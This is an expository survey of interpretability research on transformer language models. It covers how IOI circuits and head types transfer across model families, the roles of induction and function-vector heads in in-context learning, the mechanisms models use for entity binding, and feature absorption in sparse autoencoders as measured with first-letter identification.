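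The overlap also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as positive or negative movers on the colour task, but they were not among the ten most important for that task. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so two tasks are less likely to depend on the same ones.

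### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. It examined how the model answers multiple-choice exam questions, a behaviour that smaller models lack. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters picked the right letter about as often as chance, while the largest version was right 68% of the time. The paper looked at how the model finds the letter that goes with the correct answer, and left aside how it works out which answer is correct.

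The standard methods still worked. Out of thousands of components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total direct effect in favour of the right letter, and patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting components were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the right letter and copy it. To find that letter, they use information that other heads gather from the text of the right option. Merullo and colleagues took the name "content gatherer" from this study because the heads they found in GPT-2 Medium play a similar role. The same type of head seems to occur in two models, one of which is about two hundred times the size of the other.

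Lieberum and colleagues had more difficulty working out what the correct letter heads represent. On ordinary questions, three dimensions were enough to reproduce how these heads choose among the letters. They guessed that the three dimensions encode an option's place in the list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompt. Different punctuation between options made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

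The heads partly represent list position and partly something specific to A, B, C and D. The methods scaled to a much larger model, but the explanation they produced became unreliable when the labels changed. A researcher who tested only ordinary exam questions would not have found this problem.

### One task in three families of model

The Pythia models differ mainly in size, as do the GPT-2 models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which have less in common. The two OLMo models were trained on a different dataset from Pythia's. OLMoE is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

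Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend, such as heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name. Xu then ablated each group and measured the change in accuracy, which is how often the correct name was the model's top prediction out of all possible tokens. The table gives the changes for IOI in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
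| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads mattered most in each model. Xu also tested the end-year task, continuing sequences such as days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share both the same main group of heads and a similar effect size. That depends on what counts as similar, because previous-token heads were the main group for the city task in both OLMo and OLMoE, and ablating them lowered performance by 32 and 38 points respectively.

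Ablating a group of heads can lower accuracy just by disrupting the model in general. To check for this, Xu also ablated ten random sets of heads for each comparison, with the same number of heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, ablating the name movers lowered IOI accuracy by 18 points, while ablating the random sets lowered it by 0.5 on average, so the name movers do have a special role. In OLMo, the drops were 17 points for the name movers and 9.6 on average for the random sets, and the random results varied so much that the name movers may not be special.

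The random-head control matters most for the first layer, where heads do early processing that much of the model relies on. On the sequence task, ablating five particular first-layer heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 points on average. A single random draw can also mislead. In Xu's first comparison for OLMo's S-inhibition heads, ablating the random set improved accuracy by 5 points, whereas the ten later draws lowered it by 6.6 on average. Xu's table of results from the ten draws leaves out the previous-token heads, which had the largest effect on IOI.

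Xu's results also show why a head's attention is a poor guide to its function. In the city task, Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that seemed to attend most selectively to the right city. Ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. These heads in fact attended almost as much to the wrong city, and four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt.

### Why the studies disagree about Pythia

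Tigges and colleagues report that name movers and the heads that suppress the wrong name do most of the last step of IOI in Pythia. But when Xu ablated the name movers in Pythia 1B, accuracy went up. The two studies may have selected different heads, since Xu chose them by attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues also required each head to pass a test of its function and to lower the logit difference when ablated.

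Tigges and colleagues also measured a different effect from Xu. They isolated what the heads contribute directly to the logits, whereas Xu let the rest of the model respond to the ablation, so other heads could compensate, as backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. The importance of previous-token heads in Pythia doesn't by itself imply a different algorithm either, because these heads supply information to the first step of the original algorithm. It is harder to explain why ablating the induction heads, which use that information, reduced performance by only one point.

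The choice of metric matters for OLMoE too. Ablating its S-inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy but cut its average logit difference, the right name's margin over the wrong one, from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore had a substantial effect in all three models on at least one of the two measures. The models may share more of the algorithm than the accuracy results suggest, but differ in how much they depend on each part and how well they compensate for its loss.

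Xu had only one trained copy of each model. Given how much the heads varied between copies of the 51-million-parameter model, some of these differences may come from random starting weights rather than from architecture or training data.

### How well GPT-2 small does IOI

Xu used models of this size partly because a model listed as "GPT-2 124M" could not do IOI. It gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on only 57% of prompts. GPT-2 small also has 124 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% for it on the same measure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% for GPT-2 small.

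The 79.7% figure, by contrast, counts an answer as correct only if the first word the model generates is the right name. An answer that starts with a word such as "the" therefore counts as a failure, even if the model assigns the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The choice of prompts lowered the figure further. In 45 of the 300 prompts the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 93.3% of those, compared with 7.5% of the rest.

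The 57% probably comes from a model other than OpenAI's GPT-2 small. In the companion paper, Xu uses the label "GPT-2 124M" for a model with GPT-2 small's architecture that was trained on FineWeb, a newer collection of web pages. If the IOI comparison uses the same model, the 57% isn't evidence about OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which does IOI well by the usual measure. The result would also show that two models with the same architecture and size can differ greatly in their ability to do the task just because they were trained differently.

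### Architecture and size

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that how easily a model's circuits can be found depends more on its type of attention than on its size. The study compares Pythia models with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, each head computes its own keys and values, the vectors that determine which tokens it attends to and what information it copies from them. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

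Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many ablations this took, with each family's models ordered by size.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeating a random sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

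Size had no consistent effect within either family, which counts against the common assumption that circuits necessarily become more spread out as models grow. The smallest Pythia model can't do the sequence task, so its figure there means little. The difference between the families is large, but there are several reasons to doubt that it shows more concentrated circuits. Venkatesh notes that ablating one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. Six or seven heads share each set in these Qwen models, so one ablation may remove much more than it does in Pythia.

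In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer. Xu's controls show that ablating first-layer heads can do great damage whichever heads are chosen. For IOI, Venkatesh compared the top head with random heads from the middle layers, which doesn't rule out that other first-layer heads would matter as much. A head that matters for two such different tasks may do general processing of the input rather than belong to a circuit for either.

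Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. To isolate the effect of architecture, someone would have to train models that differ only in their type of attention.

### Which level of description transfers

Findings about which attention heads perform a task transfer worst. They can carry over between similar tasks in one model, as in GPT-2 Medium, but researchers have to identify the heads again in every new model, and sometimes later in the same model's training.

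Types of head transfer much better. Name movers, S-inhibition heads and content gatherers all appear in models of different sizes or from different developers. But finding a type of head in a model doesn't show how much the model depends on it. In the companion paper, Xu found three or four induction heads in each of the three larger models. Ablating them almost eliminated the ability to continue a repeated random pair, though the models were right only 1 to 5% of the time even before ablation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models on repeated blocks of random tokens and reports a very different result. Ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit it got from the repetition. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 Medium and Large, where other heads seem to compensate.

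An algorithm can also transfer, although the evidence is narrower. The steps of the IOI algorithm recur in GPT-2 Medium and several sizes of Pythia, and at least partly in the OLMo models. Only the loose three-step description fits them all, and it doesn't predict whether negative name movers will help or hurt performance, or which ablation will reduce it most. Finding that out requires experiments on each model.

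Earlier studies are therefore most useful to researchers starting on a new model as a list of head types to look for. Researchers can treat the algorithm as a hypothesis about how those heads work together. They then need to ablate each candidate group separately, compare the effect with that of ablating several random sets of heads from the same layers, and measure both accuracy and logit difference.

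## Simple tasks made harder: in-context learning and entity binding

A mechanism can appear in many models and still explain only part of how they do a harder version of its task. Induction heads form in language models of every size with more than one layer, and researchers once thought these heads might account for most of what a model learns from its prompt. Early studies of how models keep track of who has what also concluded that they use a single mechanism, after testing lists of two or three items. Later researchers tested both explanations on harder prompts and measured how much of the behaviour each one explained.

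### How an induction circuit works

Induction heads rely on previous-token heads in earlier layers, which record at each token which token came just before it. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears in a document, with each name a single token, and "Ada" appears again much later. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to "Lovelace", where the previous-token head recorded "Ada", and raises the logit of "Lovelace" as the next token. In general, the two heads continue A B … A with B.

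The rule is the same whatever A and B are, so it works even on random tokens that never occur together in ordinary text. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice and measuring how strongly each head attends, during the second copy, to the token that should come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also require the head to raise that token's logit.

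### The proposal that induction explains in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers a new case correctly when the prompt gives several worked examples, such as English words with their French translations. The other is how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start.

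Olsson and colleagues used the second measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They compared the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, where loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, a model that gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8 at position 50 and 1/4 at position 500 has losses of 2.08 and 1.39, an improvement of 0.69.

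"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers during training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted tokens late in the context than early ones. Early in training, each model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and this measure improved sharply. Changing the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time also shifted the timing of the improvement. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the improvement.

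These results led Olsson and colleagues to propose that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. Literal copying could hardly do that, so they suggested that the heads also match patterns loosely, continuing A with B when the earlier text contained something similar to A followed by something similar to B. Some of the heads they examined behaved more abstractly. The researchers considered their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models but only correlational for the claim about large ones.

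### Heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) suggested another mechanism in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. A prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" calls for "late", which appears nowhere in it. They looked for heads that carry information about the task itself, in this case "give the opposite".

Researchers first averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the probability of the right answer rose, the head was carrying information about the task. Heads that do this are called function-vector heads. The sum of their average outputs is a function vector, which can be added to the model's activations in another prompt.

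Function vectors transfer well to other prompts. On six tasks with no examples in the prompt, adding the task's vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only cases the model got right when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of X within five tokens 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

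### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt had ten worked examples and one new case. They used 26 natural-language tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the effect of ablating heads.

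They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, starting with those that scored highest as induction heads or as function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads.

The second result was misleading, because heads with high induction scores also tend to have high function-vector scores. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and the overlap in the rest was only 5 to 15%. But a typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of its model's heads. Removing a large number of induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector heads that carry the task.

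Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, but when they removed heads of one type, they kept the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did little more harm than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap widened as models grew.

They give three reasons why earlier work had reached a different conclusion:

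- Olsson and colleagues measured the improvement from the 50th to the 500th token, which doesn't track few-shot accuracy closely. Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main reason. In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced that improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank with size.
- Earlier ablations did not separate the two correlated types of head, so they attributed some of the effect of function-vector heads to induction.
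- Much of the earlier work used small models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their causal effect on few-shot prompts but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing removes only part of this advantage, since both sets of tasks have the same few-shot format. Even so, removing induction heads has nearly the same effect as removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that induction heads account for most of the model's performance on these tasks.

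Function-vector heads may not all do the same thing, either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines heads that respond to the answers in the examples, in three Pythia models, and reports that some of them work against the correct answer. These opposing heads resemble the negative name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Yin and Steinhardt's score would tend to miss them, because it ranks heads by how much they help.

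### Whether one type of head develops from the other

In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector head turn into an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a first step towards the more complex function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, function-vector heads may implement both mechanisms, with their induction scores falling as they spread their attention more widely. Yin and Steinhardt think this second explanation fits less well, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But the first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

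If induction is a necessary first step, a model that can't learn much of it should also be poor at learning tasks from examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing the training loss of a one-billion-parameter model. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the same text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. These tokens, which made up 31.7% of the data, stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them.

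By the end of training, this model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying after 5,000 steps, so it mattered which tokens were left out, not just how many. Only one of the model's 128 heads strongly matched repeated patterns, compared with 12 in the normal model.

On 34 few-shot tasks that require new answers instead of copied ones, the two models did about equally well, averaging 19.5% and 20.6% accuracy. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded examples with the same answer as the test case, the model with weaker copying scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%. Part of the normal model's success had come from copying answers out of the examples. Function-vector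 heads still developed in the model with weaker copying and still mattered for these tasks.

The results are evidence against the idea that models need a sudden burst of induction heads to learn tasks from examples. A little induction may still help, because the altered training weakened induction but didn't eliminate it. The average accuracies were also low. The main comparison used one training run per model, though additional runs and a larger pair of models gave similar results.

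Şahin and colleagues also showed that the measure used in the original proposal had been detecting copying. The measure improved suddenly in the normal model and got worse over training in the other, although both models became able to learn tasks from examples. When they calculated it only at positions where copying could not predict the token, the sudden improvement in the normal model disappeared.

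### What induction heads still contribute

Induction heads still matter for predicting text. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in three models based on a three-billion-parameter design. One had a standard architecture. Another started with four layers and grew as some of them were repeatedly duplicated during training. The third passed its activations through the same block of layers twice.

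In all three models, as Yin and Steinhardt had found, removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance, while removing induction heads did more to reduce the improvement between early and late tokens. But the two unusual models relied more on induction heads for both measures than the standard model did, so the relative importance of the two types of head depends on how a model is built and trained as well as on its size.

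The relative importance of the two kinds of head also changes over the course of a text. Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of the heads and measured the increase in loss at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The harm from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing, which makes sense because a longer text contains more earlier patterns to repeat. Towards the end of the text, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in the two unusual models but not in the standard one.

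The original proposal is therefore better supported for predicting long text than for learning a task from examples. Researchers had called both in-context learning, but the two-head circuit contributes a lot to the first and, in larger models, apparently very little to the second.

### Remembering who has what

The questions about boxes tested entity binding, which means keeping track of which things in a text belong together. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to connect Ann with pie to say what she loves. A model that cannot do this will confuse the characters in a story or the parties to a contract.

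*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) traces how explanations of binding developed. Feng and Steinhardt first proposed in 2023 that a model attaches the same internal tag to both members of a pair. Later work suggested that the tag records the pair's place in the list. To answer a question about Ann's food, the model would work out that she is in the second pair, then retrieve the food from that pair.

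Retrieval by position explained the models' behaviour well when there were two or three pairs. Studies with seven pairs also found evidence of it, but position alone predicted the models' answers less well. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to 20 groups to find out what else was involved. It tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two binding tasks, and two of those models on eight more.

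### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism finds the group's place in the list, such as "second", and retrieves the answer from that place.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the word in the question, such as "Ann", and retrieves whatever is bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word, such as "pie".

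The third mechanism handles cases the lexical mechanism cannot, because a transformer's attention cannot reach later tokens. Suppose the text includes "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" When the model processes "Tim", it hasn't yet reached "tea", so the activation at "Tim" contains nothing about tea for the lexical mechanism to find. But the activation at "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim". The model retrieves that pointer at the word "tea" in the question and passes it to the end of the prompt, where it uses the pointer to find "Tim".

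On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so correct answers can't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore made pairs of prompts for which the mechanisms would lead to different answers after patching.

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
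| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The right answers are "tea" for the original prompt and "pie" for the second. The researchers ran the second prompt and stored the activation at its last token, just before the model retrieves the answer. They then inserted this activation at the same point while the model processed the original prompt.

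If the activation means "the second group", the model should answer "jam", because Joe and jam are second in the original. If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it is a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie", which is also in the original prompt. If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

In the last test, the model might also have answered "pie" if the patched activation already contained the answer instead of a pointer to it. To rule this out, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which was nowhere in the original prompt. Patching the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", as expected if the pointer had nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did, so by then the activation contained the answer itself.

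### Position becomes unreliable in the middle

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the patched answer when it indicated a group at the start or end of the list. When it indicated a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. The model often followed one of the other two mechanisms instead, or chose a group close to the one position indicated. The positional information was still there, but it was too imprecise to identify a single group.

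The other two mechanisms took over. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its clause, the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last, and both contributed when it was in between. We would expect this pattern from the limits on attention.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also varied the length of the list from 3 to 20 groups in two models. Position became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. A list of three has only one middle group, with an end on either side, so early studies were unlikely to notice the problem.

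To combine the three mechanisms, the researchers wrote a formula for the logit of the candidate answer in each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on P, whose width σ depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights are fitted to the model's behaviour, and two of them also vary with the place in the list. In the example above, P is 2, L is 1 and R is 3. "Jam" therefore gets the peak value of the curve, "ale" and "pie" each get a fixed bonus plus a smaller value from the curve, and "tea" gets only the curve's value at the fourth place.

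They compared the formula's predicted probabilities with those of Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians, their styles and their instruments. The scores are Jensen–Shannon similarities, which equal 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap.

| Prediction based on | Answer first in clause | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
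| Imprecise position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the combined result as 95% agreement. They averaged the model's probabilities over many patched prompts for each combination of P, L and R, and the score measures how well the formula matches those averages. It doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

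The explanation based on exact position did slightly worse on average than giving every group an equal chance. But allowing position to be imprecise produced much of the improvement, even without the other two mechanisms. The earlier studies correctly found that models use position, and their main error was overstating how precisely models use it on longer lists.

### Longer text, several facts and changing facts

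Real documents rarely list their facts one after another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made their prompts more realistic by adding sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. They report this test for Gemma-2-2B on the task of identifying which box an object is in.

The balance between mechanisms changed little when filler made the text ten times as long. With even more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on positional information, which had become less precise. At 10,000 tokens, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

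The three mechanisms therefore still operated in much longer text, but their relative importance changed. The test was easier than a real document of that length because the researchers chose filler that mentioned nothing the model needed to track. In a separate test on short prompts, they randomly chose the wording of each clause from 12 versions, and the results barely changed in either of the two models tested.

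*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation of why position becomes imprecise. Zhou measured how a model's activation changes when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average change to the activation for a new list can make the model answer with the second fact when the question is about the first. In lists of four facts, adding such changes produced the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B.

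The activations for successive places in the list get closer together as the list goes on. Zhou found that places were easier to reach in this way when their activations were further from those of their neighbours. This fits the blurring that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed, though Zhou's lists had at most eight facts. Zhou also found that the models count facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name, but the models represented a question about her as a question about the second fact.

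The method worked less well in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts. Success fell to 45% in Qwen, 42% in Gemma and 14% in Llama. The models evidently still represent position in such text, but in Llama at least, other information must account for most of the answers.

A single position also isn't enough when a text gives several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages that say, for instance, where each of several people was born and where they live now. In Llama and Qwen models, the activations for the answers formed a rough grid, with one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. Moving an activation along one of these directions changed the model's answer as expected from the grid, while disturbing activations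 along random directions had little effect.

Here too, the simpler account was a special case, since a list with one fact per person is a grid with one column. But Dai and colleagues chose questions meant to require the grid. They gave the model one pair, such as Sean and his city, and asked for the matching city for Jose. They avoided asking directly where Jose lives, because the model might then use an induction head to match the wording. The experiment shows that models can use the grid, but not how often they do so on direct questions.

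Facts can also change partway through a text. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested models on prompts that list the contents of three boxes and then describe a swap between two of them. A model could update its record of every box as soon as it reads about the swap, or keep the original record and apply the swap only when it answers a question.

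Their patching experiments on Gemma and Llama models favour the second possibility. Information about the boxes affected the answer mainly after the swap, while the model retrieved the object from where the text first mentioned it. In Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The model therefore still uses the original binding, but explaining its answer also requires the heads that redirect the model from one box to another.

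### Why the simple tasks hid the other mechanisms

The simple binding experiments were a sound test of whether models use position, but they could not show that models use only position, because position rarely fails as a cue in a short list. The induction experiments had a similar limitation. They showed that induction heads affect the prediction of later tokens, but their measure of success gave a lot of credit for copying, and ablating induction heads could also remove some heads that carried information about the task.

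The simple mechanism plays a different role in the fuller account of each task. In entity binding, position is still one term in the formula, which fits much worse without it. In in-context learning, induction heads explain copying and some of the improvement on later tokens, but they contribute little to few-shot answers in the larger models. A formula that combined induction heads and function-vector heads in fixed proportions would be wrong for at least one of these behaviours.

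Both problems emerged as list length or model size gradually increased. The positional mechanism weakened in the middle of the list as lists grew from 3 groups to 20, and induction heads became less important relative to function-vector heads as models grew from 70 million parameters to several billion. With only the shortest lists or the smallest models, the original explanations would have looked adequate.

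## First-letter identification and the testing of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are hard to check because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. The passages that activate a latent most can show that it responds to words beginning with S, but not which S words it misses.

Spelling avoids this problem because a program can check a latent against the first letter of every word in a large vocabulary. A language model receives each token as a single unit, so it has to learn how the token is spelled. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, reliably identifies the first letter even for long tokens, so its activations must contain that information.

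### How a letter latent fails

Chanin and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for the model. They used the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the word, using 80% of the words and keeping the rest for testing. They looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest.

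They scored these latents on precision and recall. For the letter S, precision is the share of the latent's activating words that start with S, and recall is the share of S words that activate it. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are. A latent with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.71, for example, has an F1 of 0.81.

No SAE did as well as the probes. The results depended heavily on L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 varied from letter to letter.

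To find out why recall was low, they looked at individual words. In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 is active instead. It responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", and anyone reading its top examples would probably label it "the word *short*".

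But latent 1085 also encodes the letter S. Its output direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. That is about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, but latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the S component from its direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

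In what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, a latent appears to track a general concept but is inactive on some examples of it, because a more specific latent already includes the general concept's direction. The labels "starts with S" and "the word *short*" both look right, but neither shows that the second latent also represents the initial S when the first is inactive.

Feature splitting is a milder problem, in which several latents divide up a concept that a smaller SAE might represent with one. In an SAE for the model's first layer, one latent responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". A researcher can find both and use them together. Absorption is harder to correct for because the exceptions seem arbitrary, and there might be many of them, each due to a different single-word latent.

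Absorption also makes it harder to control a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model would name by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs this often worked, but the averages don't show how much the results varied between words, from complete success to no effect.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption happens because SAE training penalizes activating many latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" has to activate both on that word. Training can lower the penalty by making the "short" latent represent both facts.

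Chanin and colleagues proved this for a simple case. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂. The activation is f₁ for most S words and f₁ + f₂ for "short". The degree of absorption is a number δ between 0 and 1. The letter latent has encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁. The word latent has encoder direction f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

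On "short", the letter latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the word latent has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is therefore

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is exactly right for every value of δ. The average total activation, which the penalty is based on, is

p_both(2 − δ) + p_S,

where p_both is the frequency of "short" and p_S is the frequency of all other S words. It falls steadily as δ rises. If p_both is 5% and p_S is 20%, the average is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Training that favours low activation will therefore favour absorption, and the reconstruction error gives no warning because it stays at zero.

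The proof compares only solutions of this form, so it doesn't show that training must arrive at one of them. To check, the researchers trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one feature occurred only with another. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents, as TopK SAEs do, did not prevent absorption, because absorption leaves room under the limit for another latent.

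Absorption can also occur when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In another experiment, where this happened 5% of the time, the general latent had an activation of 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

### Turning the test into a score

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latents for each letter. To allow for splitting, they added a second or third latent, but only if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents. They counted one of these words as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.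 The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. The measure is deliberately conservative, since it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then begun to move information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

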